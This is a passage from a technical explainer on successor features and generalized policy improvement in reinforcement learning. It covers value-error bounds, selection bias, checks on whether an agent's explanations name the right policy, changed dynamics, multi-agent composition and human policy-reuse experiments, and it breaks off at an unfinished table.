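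Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend the GPI bound to environments whose dynamics have changed. Successor features learned accurately on a dry floor become inaccurate on a slippery one. The extended bound has an extra term that grows with the difference between the old and new transition probabilities and is zero when they are the same. They also built an agent that adjusts its predictions to new dynamics, though the adjustment is exact only for the first step after each action. On a grid-based test with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, the agent reached 93.6% on a measure they call policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a universal successor features approximator. If an agent has no such adjustment, the engineer has to measure $\varepsilon$ again whenever the dynamics change.

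### Selection bias

The winning value is too high on average, even when the errors in the candidate values average to zero, because taking the maximum favours candidates that the agent has overestimated. The table gives the expected excess when all candidates have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$.

| Number of candidates | Expected excess of the winning value |
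|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

With 100 candidates and a typical error of 0.05, the winner's predicted return is on average about 0.13 too high. This overestimate is smaller when the candidates share errors or when one is clearly better than the rest.

The bias also affects which policy the agent names. In the apple and berry problem, suppose each estimated value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.06. Policy 2's estimated value for Right then exceeds policy 1's about 12% of the time. In those cases, the agent predicts about 0.62 for policy 2 on average, although the plan is worth 0.55. An explanation that names the wrong policy therefore also tends to overstate what that policy would earn.

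Policies with noisy value estimates win too often. If ten policies are equally good, and the agent knows nine of their values exactly, the tenth wins whenever its error is positive, which is half the time. Someone reading a plot of winners would conclude that the tenth policy was especially useful on this task, but it won because the agent estimated its value inaccurately.

Selection bias does not affect the $2\varepsilon$ test if $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of any candidate. If the engineer sets $\varepsilon$ to an average error instead, too many winners will pass the test, because winning candidates have larger errors than average.

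Borsa and colleagues point out that an agent with a universal successor features approximator can apply GPI to any set of task vectors, including a set that contains only the new task's vector. With that single vector, the agent compares actions but not policies, so no policy wins by being overestimated. With hundreds of sampled vectors, it compares many more policies but also has many more chances to pick an overestimated one. Di Ventura and colleagues expect the approximator's error to be larger for vectors in regions with few training tasks. If those errors include both overestimates and underestimates, the maximum will tend to favour those vectors.

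### Correcting overestimated policies

Barreto and colleagues warn in the supplement to their paper that an overestimated value may determine the action. To address this, they keep learning about the policies that influence behaviour. After each step, the four-room agent compares what happened with what the winning policy's successor features predicted, and corrects those features. If the agent went left because it overestimated how many objects policy 137 would collect there, it finds fewer objects than predicted and lowers its prediction, and policy 137 eventually stops winning.

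The remedy corrects overestimates but not underestimates, because an underestimated policy doesn't win and so the agent doesn't correct it. Over time, the remaining errors should increasingly be underestimates, and the policy that would really earn the most may never appear in an explanation. Random exploration doesn't solve this, because the agent still updates only the winner and the policy for the current task. The robot-arm agent avoids the problem by training all four of its networks on every step, which would take a lot of computation with 250 policies.

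Adding 1 to the robot arm's rewards, as Barreto and colleagues did, helps with untrained networks, whose predictions are typically close to zero. If the arm stayed at a distance of 0.5 from the target, the true value would be −5 without the added 1, and a prediction of zero would win the comparison. With the added 1, the true value is +5 and the prediction of zero loses. The shift doesn't help with networks that have learned something but are still inaccurate.

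### Noisy and irrelevant features

Barreto and colleagues also tested how well the four-room agent performs with imperfect features. They added 15 objects in six new classes whose reward was always zero, which raised the number of features from four to ten. They added random noise with a mean of zero to every feature at every step, both with and without these objects, and varied its size. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

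Both changes reduced the agent's return, and their combined effect was roughly the sum of their separate effects. The return declined gradually, which the researchers take as evidence that the method is robust to errors in the features.

The experiment measured return, not the quality of explanations, and explanations can get worse even when return barely changes. Noise in the features adds error to the learned values, so the wrong policy wins more often when policies are nearly equal, though these mistakes reduce reward only slightly. Noise also pulls the learned task weights towards zero, as in any regression with noisy inputs. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, the action and the winner stay the same, but every predicted return in the explanation is wrong.

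The irrelevant objects cause a different problem, because the agent has to learn that their true weights are zero. Until it does, a small error in a weight, multiplied by a large feature total, can decide between two policies. An explanation that splits the margin by feature would show this, because an irrelevant class of object would appear among the reasons.

The noise was in the features. Adding errors to the successor features would test the explanation more directly, as would recording how often the winning base policy differs from the one that wins for an agent without noise.

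### Full-gradient learning

Better training can reduce $\varepsilon$. An agent learns successor features by comparing its prediction for the current state and action with a target. The target is the features of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the agent's own prediction for the next state. The difference between prediction and target is the Bellman residual. Standard methods move the prediction towards the target and treat the target as fixed, although it comes from the same network. With neural networks, this can make the predictions oscillate or diverge.

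Shrirao and colleagues instead use full-gradient learning, which adjusts the network to reduce the squared residual while accounting for how each adjustment also changes the target. This introduces a bias in environments with random transitions, because the squared residual for a single observed next state includes the variance of the target as well as the agent's real error. Averaging the target over $N$ possible next states divides the variance term by $N$, but it requires several sampled next states for the same action. In one of their continuous environments, Shrirao and colleagues had to draw these samples from the simulator.

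The experiments compared full-gradient learning with the standard method in five environments, with three training runs each. The table lists the final squared residual and the average return per episode after training on all tasks.

| Environment | Residual, standard | Residual, full-gradient | Return, standard | Return, full-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms (grid) | 0.0373 | 0.0008 | 0.41 | 3.38 |
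| Robot arm | 1.468 | 0.067 | 38.68 | 71.71 |
| Small maze | 0.374 | 0.055 | 23.82 | 29.54 |
| Medium maze | 0.325 | 0.048 | 21.00 | 27.10 |
| Large maze | 0.167 | 0.032 | 19.54 | 27.24 |

Averaging over five next states raised this method's final return by 17% to 30% in versions of the four rooms and the robot arm where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's.

These are large improvements, but they don't give an $\varepsilon$ for the test. The residual measures whether successive predictions agree with each other, and small disagreements can add up over an episode. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the error in a prediction can be up to 20 times the largest average residual. The researchers also measured the residual only for the current task's successor features, whereas an explanation usually depends on those of older policies. The residual is not a reliable guide to performance either. In the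 large maze, a version that trained on tasks in random order and averaged over next states had a higher residual than the standard method (0.230) but earned more (22.02).

Shrirao and colleagues also measured how often the agent faced near-ties. By the end of training with the full-gradient methods, a margin below 0.001 decided the action in 1.5% to 8.6% of the next states they checked. Ties between policies affected at most 1.5% of states. These low rates are encouraging for naming a winning policy, but 0.001 is a very low threshold. The square root of the smallest residual in the table is about 0.03, so many margins above 0.001 could still be due to error.

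The small maze has only seven free cells for eight goals, so the seventh and eighth tasks share a goal and their policies should have the same values. Yet ties were rare, probably because the values from two separately trained networks almost never match to three decimal places. A small number of ties therefore doesn't show that the winners are meaningful.

### Estimating ε from rollouts

The most direct way to check a candidate value is to carry out the plan it describes. A rollout is a simulated episode that begins in a chosen state. For an agent with a simulator, the engineer can estimate $\varepsilon$ as follows:

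1. Collect states from the agent's episodes on the new task, and note the winner and its action in each.
2. Return the simulator to one of these states, take the agent's action, and then follow the named policy, choosing each later action with that policy's own training weights. Record the discounted total of each feature and the discounted return.
3. Repeat this until the averages are stable, then do the same for the runner-up policy and for the best alternative action.
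4. Compare the average return with the candidate value. The largest gap over all the states is an estimate of $\varepsilon$.
5. Compare the average feature totals with the successor features to see whether the gap comes from $\psi$ or from $w$.

Step 2 should follow the named policy, not the GPI agent. In the apple and berry problem, the GPI agent earns 0.675 after a prediction of 0.65 because it switches to policy 2 in the right room. An engineer who compared these two numbers would find an error of 0.025, even though the prediction is exactly right for the named policy. In other cases, the gain from switching could hide an overestimate.

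In a deterministic environment, one rollout per plan is enough. Otherwise, the number needed depends on how much returns vary. If their standard deviation is 0.3, an average over 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.03, which is too imprecise to check a margin of 0.02. Using the same random numbers for the winner and the runner-up helps, because chance events that affect both plans equally then cancel out. At $\gamma = 0.95$, each rollout can stop after 100 steps, because later rewards are discounted to less than 1% of their value.

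Step 1 uses states where the policies won, so that the estimate includes selection bias. The estimate still comes from a sample, so states the engineer didn't check may have larger errors, and sampling noise in the averages can make the largest gap look bigger than it is. A winner that passes the test with this $\varepsilon$ is well supported but not proven.

In the sampled states, the rollouts already show which plan earns the most, so the engineer doesn't need the $2\varepsilon$ test there. The test extends the result to the thousands of steps without rollouts.

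In a small enough environment, the engineer can calculate the true successor features instead. Di Ventura and colleagues did this for a four-room grid with 104 states, which let them attribute each error to its source. The methods they compared had similar total errors, but from different sources. Neither approach works on a physical robot, since no one can return it to exactly the same state a hundred times. The engineer can only use stretches where the agent happened to take the winning policy's action at every step, and compare each one with the prediction at its start.

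### Comparing winners across training runs

Another check, which takes fewer resources, is to train the agent several times with different random seeds, which change the networks' starting values and the random exploration. The engineer then compares which policy wins in each copy, using the same states and task weights. If policy 1 wins in nine copies out of ten, its win probably isn't due to chance in one training run. If it wins in only five, the explanation should not single it out.

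Near-duplicate policies should count as one, or the copies will seem to disagree when their winners follow the same plan. Retraining may change the base policies as well as the predictions about them. To isolate errors in the predictions, the engineer can keep the policies fixed and relearn only their successor features. The check also needs more than a few copies, because a few can easily agree by chance. If two policies are equally likely to win, three copies will all have the same winner a quarter of the time, while ten copies will do so only about once in 500 cases.

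Agreement among the copies shows that the winner is stable, but it may still be wrong. If none of the copies was trained on data from the far corner of a room, they may all make the same wrong prediction about it. Rollouts would reveal this kind of error.

An ensemble of such copies, which the agent keeps and uses together, can also reduce selection bias if half of the copies choose the winner and the other half predict its return. If the two halves' errors are independent, a policy that wins because the first half overestimated it gets no advantage in the second half. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) uses the same idea for ordinary action values. The explanation remains faithful only if the agent itself chooses actions this way. If the agent acts on a single network, the ensemble can check that network's winner but should not replace it.

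### Reporting the certified steps

With an estimate of $\varepsilon$, a program can apply the test at every step and report the share of steps on which it certifies the winner and the share on which it certifies the action. For the three steps of the apple and berry episode, with $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the results are:

| State | Policy margin | Winner certified | Action margin | Action certified |
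|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | No | 0.15 | Yes |
| Right room | 0.025 | No | 0.125 | Yes |
| After path A | 0 | No | 0.025 | No |

The test certifies two of the three actions and none of the winners. To certify the first winner, the agent would need values accurate to better than 0.05, and for the second, better than 0.0125. At the last step the policies really are tied, so no winner could be certified even with exact values.

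A single $\varepsilon$ for all steps is probably too strict near the end of an episode, where the agent has less left to predict. The engineer can estimate separate values for early and late steps if there are enough rollouts. Grouping near-duplicate policies also increases the number of certified winners, because the margin is then the group's lead over the best policy outside it.

When the test certifies the action but not the winner, the explanation can still name the winner as part of what the agent computed, as long as it doesn't present that policy as the best one. For the first move, it could read:

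> The agent went Right. Its highest prediction was 0.65, for going Right and then following policy 1. In tests, its predictions were wrong by up to 0.06. Right has a higher value than Left even with errors of that size, but policy 2 might earn more than policy 1 after going Right.

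## Checking the explanation when the new task is far from the base tasks

The error $\varepsilon$ measured on one task may differ on the next. A new task can weight the same features differently or reward something that no feature records, and the environment may have changed since the agent learned its policies. Exact predictions stay exact under new weights, but a penalty that no feature records can make an explanation badly wrong while the agent's log looks the same as before.

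### New weights with exact successor features

If the successor features are exact and the features fit the new task's reward, every candidate value is correct, however far the new weights are from the base weights. But the winner is only the best of the stored policies, and all of them may perform poorly on the new task.

For example, if the agent in the apple and berry problem has only policy 1 and the weights are (0.3, 0.7), it misses the best plan, which is to take path A and then the berries, because policy 1 would take the apples there. An explanation is accurate if it describes the agent's plan as the best one it compared, but not as the best one available.

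Theorem 2 of Barreto and colleagues limits how far GPI can fall short of the best possible behaviour. If each base policy is optimal for its own base task, with weights $w_j$, then on a new task with weights $w$

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \varepsilon\right)$$

Here $Q^*$ is the best achievable value, $Q^\pi$ is the GPI agent's value, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The proof has three steps:

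1. By Theorem 1, the GPI agent does at least as well as the policy for the nearest base task, apart from the $\varepsilon$ term.
2. Suppose the rewards of this base task and the new task differ by at most $\delta$ at any step. Swapping one reward function for the other changes the best achievable value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and the value of the base policy by at most the same amount. The base policy therefore loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on the new task.
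3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\delta$ is at most $\phi_{\max}$ times the distance between the two weight vectors.

The second step makes the bound very loose because it allows for the largest possible difference in reward at every step, forever. In the four rooms, the feature vectors have length at most 1 and $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 40, so a distance of 0.5 gives a bound of 20. But the agent can collect each object only once per episode, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 13. In the extreme case, one policy collects every good object and reaches the goal, while the other collects every bad object and never reaches the goal. The twelve objects then contribute up to 1 each to the difference and the goal contributes 1, before discounting reduces the total.

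Once the agent has stored 250 policies, neighbouring tasks are typically about 0.2 apart, and even that distance only guarantees a loss of at most 8. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the agent would need a base task within 0.0025 of every possible task, which would take more than 100 million policies.

Barreto and colleagues present the theorem as formalizing the intuition that an agent should do well on a task if it has solved a similar one. The theorem does not imply that the agent will do badly on a task unlike those it has solved. In the apple and berry problem, (0.5, 0.5) is farther from its nearest base task than any other mix whose weights add up to 1, yet the agent still earns the maximum of 0.675.

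Distance also depends on the scale of the weights. Policy 1 is optimal for both (1, 0) and (2, 0), but the distance between these tasks in the theorem is 1. An engineer can fix this by measuring the distance from $w$ to the closest positive multiple of each $w_j$. The theorem still holds because policy $j$ is optimal for all these multiples.

### The nearest base task and the winner

The winning policy can come from the base task less similar to the new one. The new task at (0.4, 0.6) is closer to the berry task (distance 0.57) than to the apple task (0.85), and rescaling the base weights doesn't change that order. But policy 1, the apple policy, wins with a value of 0.64 for Right, against 0.62 for policy 2. So it would be wrong to explain the action by saying "the new task is mostly about berries, so the agent is using its berry policy".

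Policy 1 wins because it also collects 0.6 berries after Right, which cannot be seen from its training weights. As the weight on apples rises, the winner changes from policy 2 to policy 1 at 0.375, but the nearest base task changes only at 0.5. Between those two points, choosing the policy by its nearest base task gives the wrong one. The margin is not always small, since policy 1 leads by 0.09 at (0.49, 0.51).

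An explanation should therefore identify the winning policy from the agent's log and never infer it from the weights. The distance from the new task to the winner's base task is still worth reporting, so that readers can see how different the new task is from the one the policy was trained for.

### New weights with learned successor features

Suppose the agent has learned that policy 1 would collect 0.8 berries after Right, but the true figure is 0.6. On policy 1's base task, berries have zero weight, so the learned value of 0.7 for Right is correct and a test on that task would find no error. With task weights of (0.3, 0.7), the agent values going Right and then following policy 1 at 0.77 instead of 0.63. Policy 1 now beats policy 2, which is correctly valued at 0.69, so the explanation names the wrong winner.

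A new task's weights can make existing errors in the successor features matter. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) describes three sources of error on a new task: its distance from known tasks, the error in the successor features times the size of the task weights, and the error in the predicted rewards. The explanation may name the wrong winning policy if the new task shifts weight towards features that the agent predicts badly, but large weights alone are not the problem.

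The four-room agent's training loss counts errors in all features equally, so a low weight on a feature hides that feature's errors in the return but does not directly cause them. An engineer should therefore save the error in each feature total from the rollouts, not just the error in the return. The engineer can then estimate $\varepsilon$ for a new task without new rollouts by multiplying the saved errors by the new weights, as long as the policies, their successor features and the environment have not changed.

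Some wrong predictions are detectable without any rollouts. Suppose the new weights are a mix of the base weights, $w = \sum_j \alpha_j w_j$, and no coefficient $\alpha_j$ is negative. The value of any plan on the new task is then the same mix of its values on the base tasks. On base task $j$, no plan can beat policy $j$, so

$$\max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w \;\leq\; Q^*(s,a) \;\leq\; \sum_j \alpha_j \, \psi^{\pi_j}(s,a) \cdot w_j$$

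At (0.3, 0.7), the upper limit for Right is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.84. If the agent had predicted 1.0 berries for policy 1, the value of Right would be 0.91, which is impossible. The prediction of 0.77 is also wrong but stays below the limit. If a coefficient is negative, the upper limit must be calculated from the worst possible return on that base task, which makes it much looser.

Jaekyeom Kim, Seohong Park and Gunhee Kim use bounds of this kind in constrained GPI (2022), which restricts an agent's predictions on a new task to the range the bounds allow. If two predictions are above the upper limit, the agent lowers both to the same value, and the choice of winner becomes arbitrary. An explanation should also identify any value lowered this way as an upper bound rather than a prediction. The bounds can be wrong too, because they depend on learned successor features.

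The upper limit also gives a more useful measure of how good the winner is than Theorem 2 does. At (0.4, 0.6), the limit is 0.82 for both Left and Right. The winning plan is worth 0.64, so it falls at most 0.18 short of the best possible plan, which is actually worth 0.71.

### Costs that no feature records

Path A now has a puddle. Walking through it lowers the reward by 0.3, and no feature represents the puddle. The fruit weights are still (0.5, 0.5), and the agent uses them.

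| Plan | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then policy 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right, then policy 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Left, then policy 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right, then policy 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The agent reports the same winner as before, with the same policy margin of 0.10 and action margin of 0.15. It goes Right, takes path A, collects the berries and earns 0.675 − 0.3 = 0.375. Either policy alone would have earned more, 0.50 for policy 1 and 0.55 for policy 2. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the puddle makes one candidate value wrong by 0.3.

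Going Right was still the best first move, but not for the reason the agent would report. In the right room, the agent chooses the wrong action: it reports that path A is better by 0.125, but path B is actually better by 0.175.

Barreto and colleagues extended their theorem to such tasks in their 2018 paper. Let $r$ be the true reward function, $r_i$ a reward function that the features can express, ideally the closest one to $r$, and $r_j$ the reward function of base task $j$. Proposition 1 states that

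$$\lVert Q^* - Q^{\pi} \rVert_\infty \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\lVert r - r_i \rVert_\infty + \min_j \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert_\infty + \varepsilon\right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference over all states and actions. The first term is the part of the reward that the features miss. The second is the distance from the fitted task to the nearest base task, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the candidate values on the fitted task. If the features can express the reward exactly, the first term is zero and Theorem 2 follows.

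Barreto and colleagues conclude that performance should degrade gracefully as tasks move away from what the features can express. At $\gamma = 0.95$, however, a penalty of 0.3 that the features don't capture adds 12 to the bound. The explanation does not show this problem, because the agent computes its margins from the features alone.

Di Ventura and colleagues call this kind of mistake reward error, and point out that it can occur even if the agent has access to the true reward function. An engineer can look for it in the fit between the features and the rewards. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the standard formula for the best-fitting weights:

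$$w = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\,\phi^{\top}\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\phi\right]$$

The expectations are over the states and actions in the agent's data. If the agent has tried each of the six fruit-collecting choices in the apple and berry problem equally often, the fitted weights are about (0.43, 0.42). The fit spreads the puddle's penalty over all the fruit. Policy 1 still wins at the start, and the agent still takes path A.

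The puddle shows up in the residuals, the differences between real and predicted rewards. The reward on path A is 0.22 lower than predicted, while the other rewards are up to 0.08 higher. An engineer should look at the largest residual for each kind of step, because the average is less revealing (the root mean square here is 0.10). If the agent has never taken path A, the weights fit the data perfectly and the residuals are zero, so the check can't detect the puddle.

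The 2018 paper also suggests using the base tasks' rewards as the features, which makes the fit easier to interpret. Each successor feature is then an ordinary action value, the return that a policy would earn on one of the base tasks. The engineer only has to check whether the new reward is a weighted sum of the base rewards. If puddles don't affect the reward in any base task, for example, no weighted sum can represent a penalty for them.

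Ollivier derives the features that give the best average results on random new tasks, including tasks the features can't express exactly. The same features are best for reaching a random goal, for random rewards everywhere and for a few scattered rewards. The result holds for agents that stay close to a reference policy, and the paper gives no algorithm for learning these features. Ollivier also shows that the average size of the Bellman residual on new tasks doesn't help in choosing features, because it depends only on how many independent features there are.

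### Rewards that are nonlinear in the features

Sometimes the features record everything that matters, but the reward is not a weighted sum of them. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2023) tests a version of the four rooms in which each object is orange or blue and either a box or a triangle, with separate features for colour and shape. Suppose orange boxes and blue triangles are worth 1, and blue boxes and orange triangles are worth −1. If all four kinds are equally common in the data, the best-fitting weight for every colour and shape is zero. The agent would then assign the same value to collecting only good objects as to collecting only bad ones.

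Reinke and Alameda-Pineda solve this by storing more about each policy. Instead of the expected total of each feature, their agent learns $\xi^\pi(s,a,\phi)$, the expected discounted number of times that the policy will produce each complete feature vector $\phi$, such as the one for an orange box. The candidate value is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_\phi R(\phi)\, \xi^\pi(s,a,\phi)$$

where $R$ can be any function of the features. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. GPI works as before, so the winning policy and the margins keep their meaning. The engineer can split a margin by kind of object, as in "two more orange boxes and one fewer blue triangle", which is easier to understand than separate totals for colours and shapes.

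The guarantee for this method has no term for rewards that a weighted sum can't express. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda trained agents on sequences of 300 tasks, some with linear rewards and some with a random reward for each combination of properties. They also used a racing environment with continuous features. They report that their agents outperformed those using ordinary successor features for both types of reward.

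The method can represent the puddle in the apple and berry problem only because no other step happens to yield exactly (0.5, 0.6). The agent can therefore assign a lower reward to that feature vector, and policy 2 then correctly wins at the start. If the puddle were in the doorway to the right room, the method would fail, because going Left and going Right both yield (0, 0) at the first step and $R$ can assign only one reward to (0, 0).

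### Changed dynamics

Successor features describe what a policy collects in the environment where the agent learned them. Suppose there is no puddle, but a fence now closes path A, so taking that path ends the episode with nothing. At (0.5, 0.5), the agent still predicts 0.65 for going Right and then following policy 1, so it takes path A and earns nothing.

Rollouts can distinguish this problem from the puddle. With the puddle, the return is too low even though the feature totals match the stored successor features, whereas the fence makes the feature totals wrong too.

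The analysis by Nikulski and colleagues shows how fast such errors can grow. Let $\kappa$ be the largest total change in the next-state probabilities after any action, which is at most 2. A step in their proof implies that a stored candidate value can be wrong by up to

$$\frac{\kappa\, \phi_{\max} \lVert w \rVert}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, this is 400 times $\kappa\,\phi_{\max}\lVert w \rVert$. Their agent's first-step adjustment multiplies the worst case by $\gamma$, which reduces it by only 5%.

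The extension of Theorem 2 has two terms for changed dynamics. The first is small if at least one base task has weights and dynamics similar to the new task's. The second is small only if all the base tasks have similar dynamics, because any stored policy can win the comparison and determine the action if its outdated predictions are too high. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the second term is 15,200 times $\kappa\,\phi_{\max}\lVert w \rVert$. With the weights and features of the four-room task, a $\kappa$ of 0.001 would put the bound above 13, the largest possible difference between policies.

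The experiments are more encouraging. In a grid of 3 by 4 cells, an agent tries to reach a cell worth +1 and avoid one worth −1. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slips sideways. The experiments covered 620 combinations of step penalty and slipping probability, nearly all of them new to the agents, and the results are averages over five runs. Policy accuracy is the share of states in which the agent picks the optimal action.

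| Agent | What varied in training | Average error in predicted value | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | Step cost and slipping | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features approximator | Step cost and slipping | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust successor features | Step cost only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust successor features | Slipping only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The agent in the last row had the least accurate values and the second most accurate actions. It would usually choose the right action, but its explanations would include a return that was wrong by about a quarter of the goal's value. Good behaviour under new dynamics is therefore poor evidence that the agent's explanations are true.

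The universal approximator was most accurate when the slipping probability was close to the average across its training environments. It has no input that describes the dynamics, so it seems to have learned one set of predictions suited to that average. All the agents received the true task weights, and the robust agents also received the true slipping probability. In practice, an agent would have to estimate both.

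*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) treats the stored successor features as noisy measurements of those in the new environment and models them with Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty with each prediction. An explanation could report this uncertainty next to the predicted return.

Predictions can also become outdated when only the policy changes. In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, Yu and Lengyel (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in a four-room grid and then moved the goal. As the agents learned the new route, their stored predictions of which states they would visit changed too. The change was significantly smaller for predictions built from longer stretches of behaviour, such as going through a doorway into the next room. This is a reason for a GPI agent to keep its base policies fixed,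 or to relearn a policy's successor features whenever that policy changes.

### Other learning agents

An agent's teammates are part of its environment. Suppose two robots have one stored joint policy, in which both take a long route and earn 0.5 each. Each robot predicts that it would earn 0.8 by taking a short corridor, which is correct as long as the other robot takes the long route. When each applies GPI separately, both enter the corridor, block each other and earn nothing. Each robot could report that the corridor had the highest predicted return, and that report would accurately describe its computation even though the prediction was false.

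Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* that this problem is not limited to robots competing for the same space. For any team of two or more agents, they construct a task in which each agent's reward depends only on its own action, yet independent GPI does worse than every stored joint policy. Each agent's predictions assume that its teammates will follow the stored policies, but the teammates are applying GPI too. A central controller applying GPI to the team's joint actions would achieve the best possible result on the same task.

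They show that independent GPI is safe if the agents' separate choices can produce the best joint action and the stored successor features are still correct for what the team now does. Engineers explaining a single robot's action should check the second condition in particular, because the robot's candidate values are meaningless if that condition fails.

The safe alternative is for the whole team to switch policies together. In each state, the team picks the stored joint policy with the highest value and takes that policy's joint action. This never does worse than any stored joint policy. It is also easier to explain, because the team always does what the winning policy would do in that state, although another policy may win in the next one. But the team can't pursue a different goal for each agent unless a stored joint policy already does so.

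Zhao and Li also developed a learned method in which each agent's predictions depend on its teammates' objectives and a trained controller chooses which stored policy each agent follows. They tested it on a grid world and on traffic signals across a city, with nearly 200 agents. It did at least as well as both fixed rules, and it matched policies retrained for each objective. As with the option keyboard, an explanation would have to report the controller's choice.

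### Deciding whether to give the explanation

Before explaining an agent's actions on a new task, an engineer can make three measurements:

1. **Dynamics.** Calculate the Bellman residuals of the stored successor features on new transitions. Average them over many transitions and compare them with the averages from training. This check needs no rewards, and it also picks up changes in what teammates do.
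2. **Reward fit.** Fit the task weights to rewards from the new task. Add up the residuals along the winning plan and its closest rivals, discounting later ones. Barreto and colleagues suggest monitoring the same error to detect that the task has changed.
3. **Distance.** Measure the distance from the new weights to the nearest base task after rescaling. Recalculate $\varepsilon$ with the new weights, and calculate the upper limit on the best plan if the new weights are a mix of the base weights.

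| Measurement | Give the explanation | Qualify it | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The Bellman residuals are no larger than in training | They have grown, but new rollouts still favour the named plan; quote the returns from the rollouts | They have grown and there are no new rollouts |
| Reward fit | For each plan, the residuals add up to less than half of both margins | They add up to less than half of only one margin; explain only the winner or only the action | They add up to more than half of both margins |
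| Distance | The margins exceed $2\varepsilon$ and the winning value is close to the upper limit | The margins exceed $2\varepsilon$ but the limit is much higher or unknown; call the plan the best of those compared | Never because of distance alone |

If the margins don't exceed the recalculated $2\varepsilon$, the explanation needs the same caution as on any other task. The log should record the winning base policy even when the engineer withholds an explanation.

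On the puddle task, the residual on path A is 0.3 if the engineer knows what the fruit is worth. That is more than both margins at the start and in the right room, so the engineer should withhold the usual explanation. A more useful report would be:

> The agent took path A because it predicted more reward there, but its predictions leave out a penalty of 0.3 on that path. With the penalty included, path B would have earned more.

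## Inferring which policy people reuse from their choices and brain activity

Some psychologists think that people also approach a new task by comparing the solutions they learned for old tasks. A GPI agent's log records the candidate values and the winning policy, but an engineer has to check whether the agent acted as that policy would have. With a person, an experimenter can see that a choice matches an old policy but has to infer whether a comparison of values produced it.

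The inference works as follows:

1. Train people on several tasks until they reliably make the best choices, so that the experimenter knows which policies they have learned.
2. Give them a new task on which GPI and its rivals predict different choices. Show the new weights but no feedback, so that people can't learn the answer by trial and error.
3. Compare their choices with each prediction.

The second step depends on a careful choice of tasks. Suppose a person in the apple and berry problem has learned both base policies. GPI over these two policies already earns the maximum for every mix of apples and berries, so no mix could distinguish it from planning with full knowledge of the rooms. But suppose the person has trained only on the apple task, and the new weights are (0.3, 0.7):

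- Repeating the apple policy means going Left and taking the apples, for 0.30.
- Using GPI with the apple policy means going Right and taking path B, for 0.69.
- Planning with full knowledge means going Right, then taking path A and the berries, for 0.745.

Here the three strategies lead to three different places, so even a single choice is informative.

### A single test trial after training

In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) used this approach with a two-step task. As Carvalho and colleagues describe it, the same actions always led to the same states, and each state had its own features. Before each training trial, participants saw the weights that set each feature's value. The final trial used weights they had never seen. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with someone who learns where to go when hungry, with weights (1, 0, 0), and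 when groggy, (0, 1, 0), and then has to choose when hungry, groggy and looking for fun, (1, 1, 1).

Tomov and colleagues compared people's choices with four models:

- **GPI with successor features** evaluates old policies under the new weights and reuses the best one.
- **A model-based learner** knows how the states connect and what each contains, so it can work out the best choice for any weights.
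- **A model-free learner** knows which actions have paid off but has no means of recalculating their worth under new weights.
- **A universal value function approximator**, which Tom Schaul and others introduced in 2015, is a single function that takes a state, an action and the task weights and returns a value. It handles new weights by generalizing from similar ones. It has no list of policies, so there is no winning policy to infer.

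On the test trial, participants tended to choose whichever old policy earned more under the new weights, even though another choice would have earned even more. Neither the model-based nor the model-free learner predicts this.

The result comes from three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, for which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. In a 2019 preprint, Tomov and colleagues called it "strong evidence" for reuse. The published abstract omits "strong" and limits the claim to participants who could learn the task. This limit is reasonable because people who never learned the base policies have nothing to reuse, but it means the finding doesn't describe everyone who took part.

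Participants had only one test trial, so they had no chance to develop a new strategy during the test. But a single choice is very weak evidence of how any individual decided, since a person who picked the better old policy may have compared values or guessed. The evidence therefore comes from the pattern of choices across the whole group.

### The gem game

Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, collected many more choices per person and recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Two of the 2021 paper's three authors took part, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

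Their 38 participants played a game about selling gems. Each trial began with the prices of three kinds of gem, and a price could be negative. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of four cities, each with a fixed number of each gem. The profit was the sum of each gem's price times its number in the chosen city, so the prices were the task weights and the gem numbers were the features.

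The four training tasks had gem prices of (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). City 1 was best for two of these tasks and city 4 for the other two, so "go to city 1" and "go to city 4" were the two base policies. Each of the six blocks had 48 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it. The researchers shuffled the gems and cities between blocks, so each block looked like a new game but had the same structure.

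The table shows the profit in each city for the four sets of test prices, with the number of gems in brackets.

| Test prices | City 1 (120, 50, 110) | City 2 (90, 80, 190) | City 3 (140, 150, 40) | City 4 (60, 200, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
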